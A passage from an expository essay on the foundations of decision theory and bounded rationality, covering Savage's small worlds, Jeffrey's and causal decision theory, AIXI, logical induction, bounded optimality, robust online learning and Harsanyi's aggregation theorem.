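In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), the statistician Leonard Savage started from an extreme idealisation in which a person makes only one decision in his whole life, how to live. The person considers everything that could ever happen and chooses a plan that covers all of it. Savage called the complete description of these possibilities the grand world. He said he was discussing it "tongue in cheek", since actual people divide the grand decision into many smaller ones. He wanted to know when they could safely consider a smaller decision by itself.

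His example is a man called Jones, who can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his thousand dollars. In the simple model, Jones knows exactly what he will get from each choice, but each outcome is really a gamble because its value to him depends on what happens later. The convertible is worth more if he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, the money is worth more if someone in his family falls ill, and either car is a better purchase if prices are about to rise sharply.

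A small world, as Savage defined it, merges the states of the grand world into coarser ones and treats some gambles as definite outcomes. Savage suspected that nobody could come close to describing an outcome with no uncertainty left in it. If he was right, every decision model people use is a small world.

Suppose a woman thinks that inflation is as likely as not. A cash prize is worth 100 to her if prices stay steady but only 50 if they rise. She can bet on inflation or against it, and she wins the prize if she is right and nothing if she is wrong:

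- betting on inflation: 0.5 × 50 = 25
- betting against it: 0.5 × 100 = 50

An observer who thinks the prize always has the same value can try to measure her beliefs by comparing these bets with lottery tickets for the same prize. A ticket that is certain to win is worth 75 to her, the average of 50 and 100. The bet on inflation is therefore worth as much as a ticket with a one-third chance of winning, and the bet against it as much as a ticket with a two-thirds chance. The observer concludes that she gives inflation a probability of one third, although she gives it one half.

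Her choices among these bets and tickets won't reveal the mistake. They satisfy all of Savage's axioms, and the observer's model predicts them perfectly, because a third of 75 is 25 and two thirds of 75 is 50. In a coarse model, using the true probability can lead to worse advice than using a false one. An adviser who knew her true probability but used the average value of the prize would value both bets at 0.5 × 75 = 37.5 and wrongly tell her that it didn't matter which she chose.

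The false probability leads the observer to a wrong prediction when he uses it for a different prize. Suppose the new prize rises with prices, so that it is worth 75 to her whether or not there is inflation. A bet on inflation is now worth 37.5 to her, but the observer expects it to be worth 25. He therefore predicts that she will prefer a lottery ticket with a 40 per cent chance of the same prize, which is worth 30, but she takes the bet.

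Savage derived a general formula for the probability that the observer will infer:

Q(*B*) = P(*B*) × E(*h* − *g* | *B*) / E(*h* − *g*)

Here P(*B*) is the person's true probability for an event *B*, *h* and *g* are the values of the better and worse prizes, and E(*h* − *g* | *B*) is the expected difference between them if *B* happens. For inflation this is 0.5 × 50/75, or one third. The inferred probabilities match the true ones only if

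E(*h* − *g* | *B*) = E(*h* − *g*)

for every event *B* in the small world that has some chance of happening. In other words, learning that *B* has happened must not change how much better one prize is than the other. An ordinary lottery meets this condition, because the winning number has nothing to do with how much a person would enjoy a car. Cash and inflation don't meet it.

Savage called a small world a microcosm if it satisfies his axioms and has the same probabilities and utilities as the grand world. If it satisfies the axioms but may differ from the grand world, it is a pseudo-microcosm. He found that the utilities always match, because each coarse outcome can keep its expected utility from the grand world, so only the probabilities can differ. Checking them requires knowing how the values of the prizes vary in the grand world, which is the question people use a small world to avoid.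 Savage thought people were unlikely to mistake a pseudo-microcosm for a microcosm, but he had no practical test for telling them apart and called this "ground for caution".

Offering a second kind of prize is a partial test. The woman prefers to bet against inflation when the prize is cash, but doesn't mind which way she bets when the prize rises with prices. This violates Savage's axiom that the size or kind of prize shouldn't affect which of two events a person would rather bet on. The observer then knows that the value of at least one prize depends on inflation, but her choices don't show which. He could keep his probability of one third and the constant value of 75 for cash, and suppose that the other prize is worth 112.5 with inflation and 56.25 without it. This model also predicts all her choices. He can reject it only if he knows something about money that he didn't learn from watching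 her bet.

### Outcomes with more detail

The natural remedy is to include inflation in the description of the outcome, so that "winning the cash while prices rise" is worth 50 and "winning the cash while prices are steady" is worth 100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains why this causes trouble in Savage's theory. To derive unique probabilities, Savage assumed that a person can rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including one that gives her "winning the cash while prices rise" in a state where prices are steady. Adding detail to the outcomes makes their values more stable, but it also makes more of the assignments she must rank impossible.

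*A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2018) uses one of Savage's own examples to show how much his proof requires of people. A man making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. For each outcome, Savage's proof requires an option that gives the man that outcome in every state. One such option must give him a good six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten. He has to imagine this impossible omelette and decide how much he would like it compared with the omelettes he can really make.

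Gaifman and Liu proved that Savage's theory needs only two options that each give the same outcome in every state, as long as one is better than the other and the theory covers only options with finitely many possible outcomes. They also removed Savage's requirement that people have preferences about infinite combinations of events. These changes make the ideal agent less strange, but it can still reason and calculate without limit.

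Their repair doesn't remove the problem of inflation, because if the observer chooses "the cash prize" and "nothing" as the two constant outcomes, he will again infer a probability of one third. Savage had already noticed that two outcomes with truly constant values would be enough to get the probabilities right, but someone still has to know which outcomes those are.

### Jeffrey's formula

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey published a theory in 1965 that doesn't have this difficulty. He treated acts, states and outcomes all as propositions, and let people have beliefs and desires about any of them. If *p* is a proposition and *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the different ways it could be true, of which exactly one must hold if *p* does, then its desirability is

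Des(*p*) = Σ P(*pᵢ* | *p*) × Des(*pᵢ*)

where P(*pᵢ* | *p*) is the probability of *pᵢ* given *p*. An option is worth the probability-weighted average of the ways it could come true.

Suppose again that the woman bets against inflation for the cash prize. She loses with probability 0.5, which is worth 0, and wins with probability 0.5, which is worth 100, so the bet is worth 50. Now divide winning into two cases. If she wins, she will spend the money on travel with probability 0.4, which is worth 130, and save it with probability 0.6, which is worth 80. The bet is then worth

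0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 130 + 0.3 × 80 = 50

as before. The value of 100 was already the average of the two cases, since 0.4 × 130 + 0.6 × 80 = 100, and their weights of 0.2 and 0.3 are the old weight of 0.5 divided in the same proportions. In general, if *pᵢⱼ* is one of the ways *pᵢ* could be true, then

P(*pᵢⱼ* | *p*) = P(*pᵢ* | *p*) × P(*pᵢⱼ* | *pᵢ*)

Multiplying both sides by Des(*pᵢⱼ*) and summing over *j* gives P(*pᵢ* | *p*) × Des(*pᵢ*), which is the original term. Splitting the outcomes repeatedly therefore leaves the total unchanged. No error accumulates, unlike when nearly equivalent states in a decision process are merged, where the losses can grow with each round.

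By the same rule, the adviser was wrong to value winning at 75 for both bets. In Jeffrey's theory, "she bets on inflation and wins" is worth 50 and "she bets against it and wins" is worth 100. Anyone may use the coarse categories of winning and losing, as long as they average the value of winning over the cases in which that particular bet wins. The adviser averaged over all cases instead.

Jeffrey's formula also lets the probabilities of the states depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit, where the states are how long she will live. Suppose a long life is worth 100, a short one is worth 50, and smoking adds 5 in either case. She has a 50 per cent chance of a long life if she smokes and a 70 per cent chance if she quits. If she uses 60 per cent for both options, smoking scores 85 and quitting 80. With the correct conditional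 probabilities, smoking scores 80 and quitting 85. Savage's theory would require her to describe the states differently, for instance by how her body reacts to tobacco, so that her choice doesn't affect their probabilities.

### Joyce and the causal version

This answer is right if smoking shortens her life. But suppose that smoking is harmless, and that a gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to die young. The conditional probabilities could be the same, so quitting would still score higher under Jeffrey's formula, although it would only be a sign that she probably lacked the gene. Causal decision theorists think people should judge an act by what it causes. If she thinks she is equally likely to smoke or quit, her overall chance of a long life is 60 per cent. Causal decision theorists would use that figure for both options and recommend smoking.

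Causal theories need a separate argument to show that their results don't depend on the level of detail. The philosopher David Lewis's version uses what he called a rich set of states. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* explains that a set is rich if each combination of an act and a state describes the outcome so fully that learning how things depend on the agent's acts wouldn't change its value. Few everyday descriptions are that complete. According to *Interventionist decision theory* (2017), the philosopher James Joyce argued that Lewis's theory is inadequate because it therefore doesn't apply to the small-world decisions that people face in real life.

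Joyce's causal theory gives an act the same value however one divides up the possibilities, as a forum question titled *Decision theory and partition dependence* notes. The algebra above shows how this is possible, since it doesn't depend on where the probabilities come from. One can replace the probabilities given that a person acts with the probabilities that would hold if she were made to act, and the fine cases will still add up to the coarse ones, provided that the same probabilities also determine the value of each coarse case. Small-world and grand-world judgements are then guaranteed to agree. They may disagree if someone weighs the coarse cases causally but calculates their values from ordinary conditional probabilities.

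### Less certain probabilities and utilities

A drawback of Jeffrey's theory is that a person's preferences may no longer determine her beliefs. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved in the 1960s that preferences meeting certain conditions fit Jeffrey's formula, but in general they fit it with more than one set of probabilities and desirabilities.

Suppose a man gives a fine weekend a probability of 0.4 and a desirability of 3, and a wet one a probability of 0.6 and a desirability of −2. Another man gives a fine weekend a probability of 0.6 and a desirability of 2, and a wet one a probability of 0.4 and a desirability of −3. They disagree about which weather is more likely. But if they agree about coin tosses and nothing else matters to them, they rank every proposition in the same order. Consider "either the weekend is fine, or it is wet and this coin lands heads". It is worth

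(0.4 × 3 − 0.3 × 2) / 0.7 = 0.86

to the first man and

(0.6 × 2 − 0.2 × 3) / 0.8 = 0.75

to the second. In general, whatever is worth *v* to the first is worth 6*v*/(6 + *v*) to the second. This number rises whenever *v* does, so the order never changes. The trick would fail if the first man considered something worse than −6. If a person's desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, all such tricks fail and the probabilities are unique.

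Economists have traditionally wanted to infer everything about beliefs from preferences. Jeffrey's theory does not allow this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests may be one of the main reasons they have largely ignored it. Joyce thinks Jeffrey was right that preferences alone do not determine beliefs, and that Savage got a unique answer only by making his conditions too strong. The inflation example supports Joyce, because the unique answer there, one third, was false. Joyce's remedy is to add conditions on which propositions a person considers more likely. If the two men can say which weather they expect, the ambiguity goes away. The philosopher Richard Bradley also got a unique answer, by including "if this, then that" statements among the things people have preferences about.

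### Attitudes that nobody has worked out

Jeffrey's result supports realism about rationality, because it shows that a theory of ideal agents can yield the same advice at every level of detail. But it assumes that the agent's coarse values are averages of her fine ones. Suppose someone asks the woman what the cash prize is worth, and she says 80. When he mentions inflation, she says the prize is worth 50 with inflation and 100 without it, and that both are equally likely. Those answers average to 75. The theory implies that she has made a mistake somewhere, but she could correct it by changing any of the four numbers. The more detailed answers aren't necessarily better, since she may know from long experience what money is worth to her and be guessing about inflation.

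She also can't settle the matter by using the finest level of description, because Bolker's theorem assumes that every possibility can be divided further, for instance by another coin toss. Savage's grand world does have a finest level, but no person could describe it, let alone assign a probability and a utility to each part. The effort needed even to approximate these probabilities and utilities is a problem for theories of bounded rationality.

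*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) draws on agent foundations to argue for Jeffrey's framework. It requires a model to include everything the agent can think about, including her own acts, and to leave out whatever she considers impossible. Savage's framework fails the second requirement because it makes her rank impossible options. One commenter objected that Jeffrey's framework asks more of the agent in another way, because she must supply a much more structured set of things to have preferences about. The objection is fair, because Jeffrey lets people use whatever description they like only by assuming that their attitudes to all the other descriptions are already in order.

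The statistician Glenn Shafer (1986) argued in *Savage Revisited* that real people construct their probabilities, preferences and small worlds while thinking about a decision, rather than reading them off from a complete set they already have. On his view, an expected-utility calculation is an argument that compares the decision to a gambler's choice in a game of pure chance, and it is only as good as the comparison. This fits Savage's own condition well. In a lottery, the draw doesn't affect what the prizes are worth, so the small world gives the right probabilities. The less a decision resembles a lottery in this respect, the less one can trust the small world's probabilities.

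The economist Ken Binmore (2017) reports in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage himself called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside a small world. Binmore uses the term for something narrower than a coarse model. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains that Savage contrasted the proverbs "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it", and that a world is small in this sense if one can always look before leaping. The woman's bets on inflation would qualify once someone had listed the prizes and their value in each case. Jones's choice of a car probably wouldn't, since he can't foresee everything that will affect how much he enjoys it.

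## Ideal agents and limits on computation

Calculating an expected utility takes time, and working out the probabilities that go into it takes more. Even Savage's small worlds can be too large for these calculations. Demski would still start from an ideal reasoner and add real limits. Ngo considered this approach unpromising if the ideal was incoherent. In the review thread, he said that if AIXI isn't useful to study, a computable version of it probably isn't either, though he knew almost nothing about that version and hadn't yet argued the general point thoroughly.

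Demski thought the starting point had already proved useful, because people can handle many gambles by treating money as utility and calculating expected values. He admitted that this doesn't always work well. Suppose a gambler can repeatedly bet any share of her money, with a 60 per cent chance of doubling her stake and a 40 per cent chance of losing it. To maximise her expected money, she should stake everything each time, but then she has a 99.4 per cent chance of losing it all within ten rounds. To make her money grow fastest in the long run, she should stake a fifth of it each time.

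### AIXI and the choice of language

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, the agent with unlimited computing power, around 2000. Its hypotheses about the world are computer programs. AIXI discards the programs that conflict with what it has observed, and chooses the plan with the highest value of

Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) × V(plan, *q*)

where the sum runs over every remaining program *q*, ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits, and V is the total reward the plan would earn if *q* were true. A 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one millionth. Demski valued AIXI for turning Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, into a number. But no machine can run AIXI, because no algorithm can tell in general which programs will ever produce an output.

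The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. If a 1,000-bit program can translate between two languages, switching from one to the other can change a hypothesis's weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. A reasoner who only makes predictions will eventually recover from this. Ray Solomonoff, whose theory of prediction Hutter built on, proved a limit on the total squared error over an endless series of yes-or-no predictions. An extra 1,000 bits raise that limit by only about 347.

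An agent may never recover from a bad prior, because its actions determine what it observes. Suppose AIXI's language gives a weight of 0.99 to a world where doing anything but sitting still ends all future reward, and 0.01 to a world where acting earns 1 per step. Sitting still earns 0.1 per step in both. Acting is then worth 0.01 per step on average, so AIXI sits still. The two worlds look the same to an agent that sits still, so if AIXI is in the second world, it never finds out.

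Jan Leike and Hutter proved a general result of this kind in 2015. For almost any computable way of behaving, there is a language that makes AIXI behave that way for as long as the expected reward from doing so is more than negligible. They also showed that an existing measure of intelligence based on the same weights depends entirely on the choice of language, and concluded that AIXI is a relative theory. This is good evidence for Ngo's doubt about the limit. Even with unlimited computing power, AIXI has no single best way to act until someone chooses a language, and the theory gives no rule for choosing one.

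AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, considers only programs that are at most *l* bits long and run for at most time *t* per step. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its expected reward, and AIXItl uses only programs proven never to overestimate that reward. It then takes the action with the highest estimate. A step takes roughly *t* × 2*ˡ* operations, so even with a limit of 1,000 bits, it takes about 10³⁰¹ times as long as running one program. Demski thought AIXItl forced an uncomputable idea into a computable form without producing any new insight. He preferred logical induction because making it computable also solved new problems.

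### Prices for unproved sentences

The umbrella model assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Real reasoners don't. Someone can know all the rules of arithmetic and still be unsure whether a 500-digit number is prime. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published a theory of this kind of uncertainty in 2016. They imagined a market where a share in a mathematical sentence pays £1 if the sentence is true, and where the price of the share is the reasoner's probability for the sentence. On each day:

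1. A theorem prover adds to the list of proved sentences.
2. The reasoner sets prices between 0 and £1.
3. Traders buy and sell at those prices. A trader is any program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days, and whose orders change smoothly with the prices.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, across every way the open questions could still turn out. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader exploits its market. For example, if a sentence costs 40p and its negation costs 50p, a trader can buy both and gain 10p whichever is true, as in a Dutch book. A reasoner that made mistakes of this size for ever would lose an unlimited amount, so a logical inductor eventually stops making them.

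Garrabrant and colleagues' reasoner simulates more traders each day, limits each one's budget, and adds up their orders to form a single combined trader. Because the orders change smoothly with prices, there are always prices at which the combined trader can't gain. At those prices it buys only shares that already cost £1 and sells only shares that cost nothing. The reasoner finds prices close enough to these and uses them.

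Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's prices converge to consistent probabilities. The inductor also learns patterns long before it can prove them. If a program can quickly list one theorem a day, the price of each theorem on the day it is listed approaches £1, even if the proofs would take far longer to find. If no trader can find a pattern in the distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10p for digits too far along to calculate.

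These guarantees hold only in the long run. Someone could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense and the reasoner would still be a logical inductor, since no trader can win an unlimited amount in a million days. There also can't be a general formula for how long to wait. If a formula gave, for every sentence, a day by which its price would be within 25p of its final value, a computer could check whether the price was above 50p on that day. This would separate every provable sentence of arithmetic from every refutable one, which logicians have proved no algorithm can do.

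Logical induction therefore answers part of Ngo's objection, because it gives an exact and coherent standard for a reasoner that runs on a computer. But it provides no error bound for any particular day, so an engineer can't use it to decide how far to trust a probability assigned that day.

### The best program for a given machine

In 1995 Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed judging programs instead of actions. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program has the highest value of

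V(*l*, *M*, *E*)

among all the programs *l* that its machine *M* can run, where V is the expected utility of running the program on *M* in the environments *E*. This makes computing power an input, as Filan hoped a theory of bounded rationality would.

It also avoids the problem of incoherence. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can hold only finitely many different programs, so at least one of them must be the best, whether or not perfect rationality makes sense. But finding it may be hopeless, because one kilobyte of memory can hold any of about 10²⁴⁶⁶ programs, and we can't tell from the definition what the best one looks like or whether it resembles the best one for a slightly larger machine.

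Russell and Subramanian therefore also studied a looser standard. A program meets it if running on a machine some fixed number of times faster lets it do at least as well as any program on the original machine, once the problems are complex enough. Suppose an agent has a good method for any deadline it knows in advance, but this time it doesn't know the deadline. It can run the method for one second, then again for two, four, eight and so on, and use the last finished answer. If it has to act after 14 seconds, its last finished run lasted four seconds. In general, that run lasted more than a quarter of the available time, so a machine four times as fast provably makes up for not knowing the deadline, and people can build on that guarantee.

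Psychologists use a similar idea, resource-rational analysis, to explain human behaviour. They assume that people make the best use of limited time and mental capacity, derive how people should then think, and compare this with what they do. Edward Vul and colleagues, for example, asked in 2014 how many possibilities a person should imagine before choosing between two options. Suppose the probability that the first option is right is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person imagines outcomes with the correct probabilities and goes with the majority:

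| Outcomes imagined | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% |
| 3 | 70.0% |
| 5 | 71.4% |
| No limit | 75.0% |

If imagining an outcome takes one second and acting takes two, an agent makes the most correct decisions per minute by imagining just one outcome per decision. Imagining three is worthwhile only if acting takes more than 39 seconds.

This fits an experimental result called probability matching. Suppose a light appears at random, on the left in 70 per cent of trials and on the right in the rest. Someone who always guesses left will be right 70 per cent of the time. Many people instead guess left about 70 per cent of the time, and are right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of the time. People would do this if they imagined one outcome on each trial and guessed it. But with enough practice, feedback and money at stake, many people learn to guess left nearly always. A resource-rational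 theorist can say that the stakes made it worth thinking harder. To test this, she would have to measure separately how large a reward makes the extra thinking worthwhile, since a figure chosen afterwards can fit either result.

### When approximation is also too hard

Vul's calculation assumes that people can imagine outcomes in proportion to their correct probabilities. In complicated problems this can be as hard as calculating the probabilities exactly. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij argued in 2011 that approximation doesn't generally make ideal Bayesian inference feasible.

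A short proof covers estimates that are accurate to within a factor of two. Suppose someone tosses 60 fair coins, and a statement *S* is true if the results satisfy a long list of conditions, such as "coin 3 is heads or coin 17 is tails". The probability of *S* is the number of combinations that satisfy all the conditions, divided by 2⁶⁰, so it is exactly zero if no combination does. Anyone who could estimate this probability that accurately could therefore tell whether the conditions can be satisfied.

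Computer scientists call that problem NP-hard. No known method solves every case without the time growing explosively as the problem gets larger, and most of them think none exists. Checking every combination of 60 coins at a billion a second would take about 37 years, and 70 coins would take about 37,000. Kwisthout and colleagues considered several other senses of "approximate", including finding an explanation almost as probable as the best one and being right with high probability, and found that these were also intractable in general.

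Intractability remains a problem even if people only behave as if they did the ideal calculation, which economists and psychologists often say is enough. To come close to the ideal answer in every case, their brains would need a fast approximate method for an intractable problem. Van Rooij and her colleagues concluded that a theorist has to restrict the problem. For example, Bayesian inference is much easier if each variable has few possible values and the connections between variables nearly form a tree.

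A restricted theory is less general but makes better predictions. A psychologist can check whether the situations people handle well meet the restriction, and whether people do much worse in situations that don't. If they do, the theory also shows where the ideal model will stop working, just as we know that Newton's formula becomes inaccurate at very high speeds.

### Deciding how to decide

Someone who has to choose how to think faces a further problem, which *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) illustrates with the decision of how much to save for retirement. Thinking about that decision takes effort, so a theory of bounded rationality should include the choice of how to think about it. But making that choice also takes effort, so the theory should include the choice of how to make it, and so on without end.

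Some theorists study the limit of this infinite series of decisions and use the solution there to determine what the person should do. Thorstad objects that such a limit has little to do with real people, who know few facts about their own higher-order thinking. Jon Elster proposed stopping at some level and accepting an option that is good enough. But the person then has to decide what counts as good enough, which is another decision about how to decide.

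Thorstad's own answer is to judge each level separately. Suppose a traveller can compare every hotel in a city and find a room worth 100 to her, using time and effort worth 15. She can also take the first room that meets a few requirements, which would be worth 90 on average and use time and effort worth 2. The second method is better, because it leaves her with 88 on average instead of 85. If it leads her to a room worth 80 when the best available is worth 100, Thorstad says that she was rational to use the method but irrational to book the room. Each level has its own well-defined best option, so nobody has to solve all the levels together. People probably face only the first few levels, since they can't deliberately control their thinking beyond those.

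This removes the threat that a limited agent has no rational option. It helps less in predicting what she will do, because knowing which room is best doesn't reveal which one she will book. An observer also has to know her method and, if she chose it well, how much time and effort thinking takes her. Judging each level separately doesn't make the best method easier to find. Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by leaving the choice of program to a designer, who may then face an intractable search herself.

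### Where an agent keeps its preferences

In *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, Aronowitz raises a different problem for theories of limited agents. She argues that almost every such theory has a rival that fits the same behaviour but divides the agent into significantly different parts.

Her example is a diner who slightly prefers aubergine to Xi'an noodles. The diner notices the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which she has always liked less than Xi'an noodles, and orders the Xi'an noodles instead. Experiments have found many reversals of this kind. They look irrational, since an option the diner won't choose shouldn't change how she ranks the other two.

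Andrew Howes and colleagues explained such reversals in 2016 by supposing that people have fixed, consistent values but can observe them only through noise. The diner can then learn something about her own values from the menu. Suppose she values the aubergine at 5.5, and for all she knows the Xi'an noodles could be worth anything from 0 to 10 to her, with an average of 5, so she orders the aubergine. If she learns that the noodles are better than another dish drawn from the same range, their expected value rises to 6.7, so she should order them instead.

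The rival theory adapts an idea of the philosopher Thomas Icard. It uses the same mathematics, but treats the diner's preferences as only her tendencies to produce one ranking or another when she considers a menu. These tendencies need not come from stored values, just as balls dropped through a board of evenly spaced pegs pile up in a bell curve although no part of the board contains a description of one. On this theory, the diner isn't trying to discover what she really prefers, and her preferences are more complicated than a fixed ranking.

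*Moving from Levels & Reduction to Dimensions & Constraints* (Danks, 2013) explains what might help to decide between such theories. The mathematics of a cognitive model doesn't determine which of its parts are supposed to exist in the mind, but someone who thinks the mind stores a particular piece of information should expect it to affect several tasks. If the diner has stored values, they should affect what she orders, how much she would pay for each dish, and how disappointed she is when a dish runs out. Such effects would be evidence for stored values, though a defender of tendencies could add matching tendencies for the other tasks.

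The difference matters if someone wants to idealise the diner. If she has stored values, then without the noise she would always order the dish she values most, but if she has only tendencies, removing the noise leaves no particular ranking. Both theories can fit everything she does now and still have different implications for what a more rational version of her would do. Ngo's friend assumed that there was a correct way to scale him up, but if Aronowitz's argument is right, his behaviour alone may not be enough to identify it.

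### Guarantees instead of forecasts

Kosoy's comparison with complexity theory sets a less demanding standard for a theory of agents. The theory should describe which problems an agent can learn to solve, how well and with what resources, but it need not predict every choice the agent makes. She also compared a theory of how to give AI systems the right goals to the theory behind cryptography, where engineers still have to find a practical version of a method and make sure that the theory's assumptions hold.

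One commenter objected that people can often work out what an algorithm will do by analysing it instead of running it, as with a simple program that calculates Fibonacci numbers. Kosoy agreed that people can predict some properties of an agent, and even its exact output if the problem it is solving is easy. She hoped people would be able to prove that an AI system was safe.

In her own programme, she tries to avoid assuming realizability, which means that one of the agent's hypotheses completely and correctly describes the world. AIXI relies on this assumption, which fails in a world that contains another AIXI, because AIXI considers only computable worlds and is itself uncomputable. Ordinary learners have the same difficulty with one another. If Alice considers only certain strategies that Bob might play, the strategy that does well against all of them may not be among them. Bob, who reasons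 as she does, may then play a strategy that she never considered.

Kosoy's remedy is to let each hypothesis describe only part of the world. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a car whose driver might do anything. The laws of physics don't determine where the car will be in a second, but they rule out most places. The learner predicts a set of possible results, and makes a mistake if the set leaves out what happens or includes something that the true hypothesis rules out.

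Kosoy proved that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the best possible number of mistakes in *N* predictions stays below a fixed number, grows like √*N*, or grows in proportion to *N*, depending on the set of hypotheses. For 10,000 predictions, the second pattern means roughly hundreds of mistakes. In the third, the learner keeps making mistakes at about the same rate. She had hoped for this kind of classification, but the theorem assumes that one of the partial hypotheses is true and that none of them involves probabilities.

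For decisions, Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, let each hypothesis assign a set of probability distributions to every action. Nature can choose any distribution in the set, and can choose differently each time. They compare the learner with the best reward that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee:

regret = *T* × V* − total expected reward

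Here *T* is the number of decisions, and V* is the highest average reward that any single action guarantees. Suppose a courier can take a road that averages 20 to 40 minutes, depending on other drivers, or a path that averages 28 to 32. The path guarantees an average of at most 32 minutes, and the road at most 40. A courier who starts out knowing neither range therefore has low regret if he eventually averages about 32 minutes or less.

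This standard can be undemanding, because the guaranteed reward may be close to nothing if the only true hypothesis is that other people might do anything. But several partial hypotheses can be true at once, and Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low regret for all of them does about as well as the highest reward that any of them guarantees. They determined which sets of hypotheses allow regret to grow no faster than *T* raised to some fixed power less than 1. However, their upper and lower bounds don't match, and they didn't address how long the calculations would take.

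In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a case where both the learning and the calculations are feasible. The actions and outcomes are points in two balls, the reward depends linearly on both, and each hypothesis consists of linear constraints on the average outcome. The learner repeats an action until the results have drifted far enough from what it expected, then revises its estimate of the constraints. Its regret over *T* decisions grows like √*T*, apart from logarithmic factors, and no learner can do better than √*T*. Kosoy and Pathak had proved a bound of *T* to the power ⅔ mostly by themselves, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used their notes to improve it to √*T*. Over a million decisions, ignoring the other factors, this lowers the bound on average regret per decision from 0.01 to 0.001.

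Shah had said he would be surprised if theories of embedded rationality came with tight error bounds. This bound is tight in how it grows with *T*, but it also depends on the number of dimensions and other features of the problem, and it applies to a very simple kind of decision.

Small changes also make the problem intractable. It becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, which matters because lists of probabilities that add up to one form a simplex. Some other shapes for the set of actions have the same effect, as does a slightly more complicated kind of constraint. In these cases, even an agent that knows the true hypothesis can't find its best action efficiently. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which choosing an action is easy once the agent knows the truth, but learning the truth is intractable. Their results therefore support van Rooij and her colleagues'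 view that a theory of what agents can do has to specify which problems they face.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first working prototype of this kind of agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The prototype keeps a set of imprecise hypotheses, updates them, and picks the action with the best worst-case value. In a small test where nothing justified assigning probabilities to the possibilities, its worst-case regret was lower than that of ordinary learning agents. It can handle only problems that have a finite number of outcomes and in which the agent's situation doesn't change from one decision to the next.

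Applying any of this to modern AI would require a theory of how neural networks learn. Kosoy lists this as one of three current aims in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a request for funding to hire a third researcher for her group. She hopes to explain how learners exploit the fact that complicated things are made of simpler parts, which might show why deep learning generalises or lead to competing methods with strong guarantees. Another aim is a theory of agents that reason about their own reasoning, which would cover uncertainty about logic and irreversible dangers like the one that kept AIXI from acting.

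## Whether a group of rational agents is a rational agent

Kosoy's learners treat other people as part of their environment, but an economist who applies the umbrella formula to a company treats all its people as one agent. The simplest way to test the economist's assumption is to suppose that every member of a group is an idealised rational agent and work out whether the group must be one too.

### Adding up utilities

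In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved what a group would have to want if it were a rational agent that respected its members' wishes. His theorem concerns lotteries whose odds everyone knows, and it assumes that:

1. Every member maximises expected utility.
2. The group also maximises expected utility.
3. If every member is indifferent between two options, the group is too.

It follows that the group's utility for an outcome *x* is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice:

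U(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*) + *c*

If the group must also prefer any option that some members prefer and none opposes, the weights can all be positive.

Suppose Alice values a week by the sea at 10, in the mountains at 0 and in a city at 5, while Bob values them at 0, 10 and 5. A coin toss between the sea and the mountains is worth 5 to each of them, the same as the city, so the group must be indifferent between the toss and the city. Because the group maximises expected utility, it must value the toss at the average of the sea and the mountains. If it values the sea at 6 and the mountains at 4, it must therefore value the city at 5. The full proof extends this reasoning to every combination of options, and only a weighted sum satisfies all the resulting conditions.

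This excludes some groups that seem sensible. A group that cared only about its worst-off member would value the city at 5 and the other two holidays at 0. It would therefore value the toss at 0 and prefer the city, although Alice and Bob are each indifferent between the toss and the city.

Harsanyi assumed that the group maximises expected utility, so his theorem can't show that real groups do. The theorem also doesn't determine how much weight each member's utility gets. Doubling all of Alice's utilities and halving her weight leaves the group's preferences unchanged, so "equal weights" has no meaning until someone decides how to compare her utilities with Bob's.

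### Agreement for opposite reasons

Real people also disagree about the odds. Suppose Alice and Bob own a shop and are thinking of moving it to a street where a railway station may open. Alice wants a busy shop and Bob wants a quiet one. Staying where they are is worth 0 to both, and moving has these values:

| | Station opens | No station |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 | −12 |
| Bob | −12 | 10 |

Alice thinks the station will open with probability 0.8, and Bob thinks 0.2. Moving is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = 5.6 to each of them, so they both want to move. But a group that gives their utilities equal weight values the move at −2 whether or not the station opens, so it should stay put regardless of the probability it assigns to the opening.

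Weighting Alice's and Bob's utilities differently can make the group accept this proposal, but not every proposal they both favor. If Alice's utility counts double, the group agrees to move as long as it gives the station a probability above 0.64. But suppose each loss is 36 instead of 12. Alice and Bob still want to move, since the expected utility is 0.8 for each of them, while the group values the move at −16 with the station and −62 without it.

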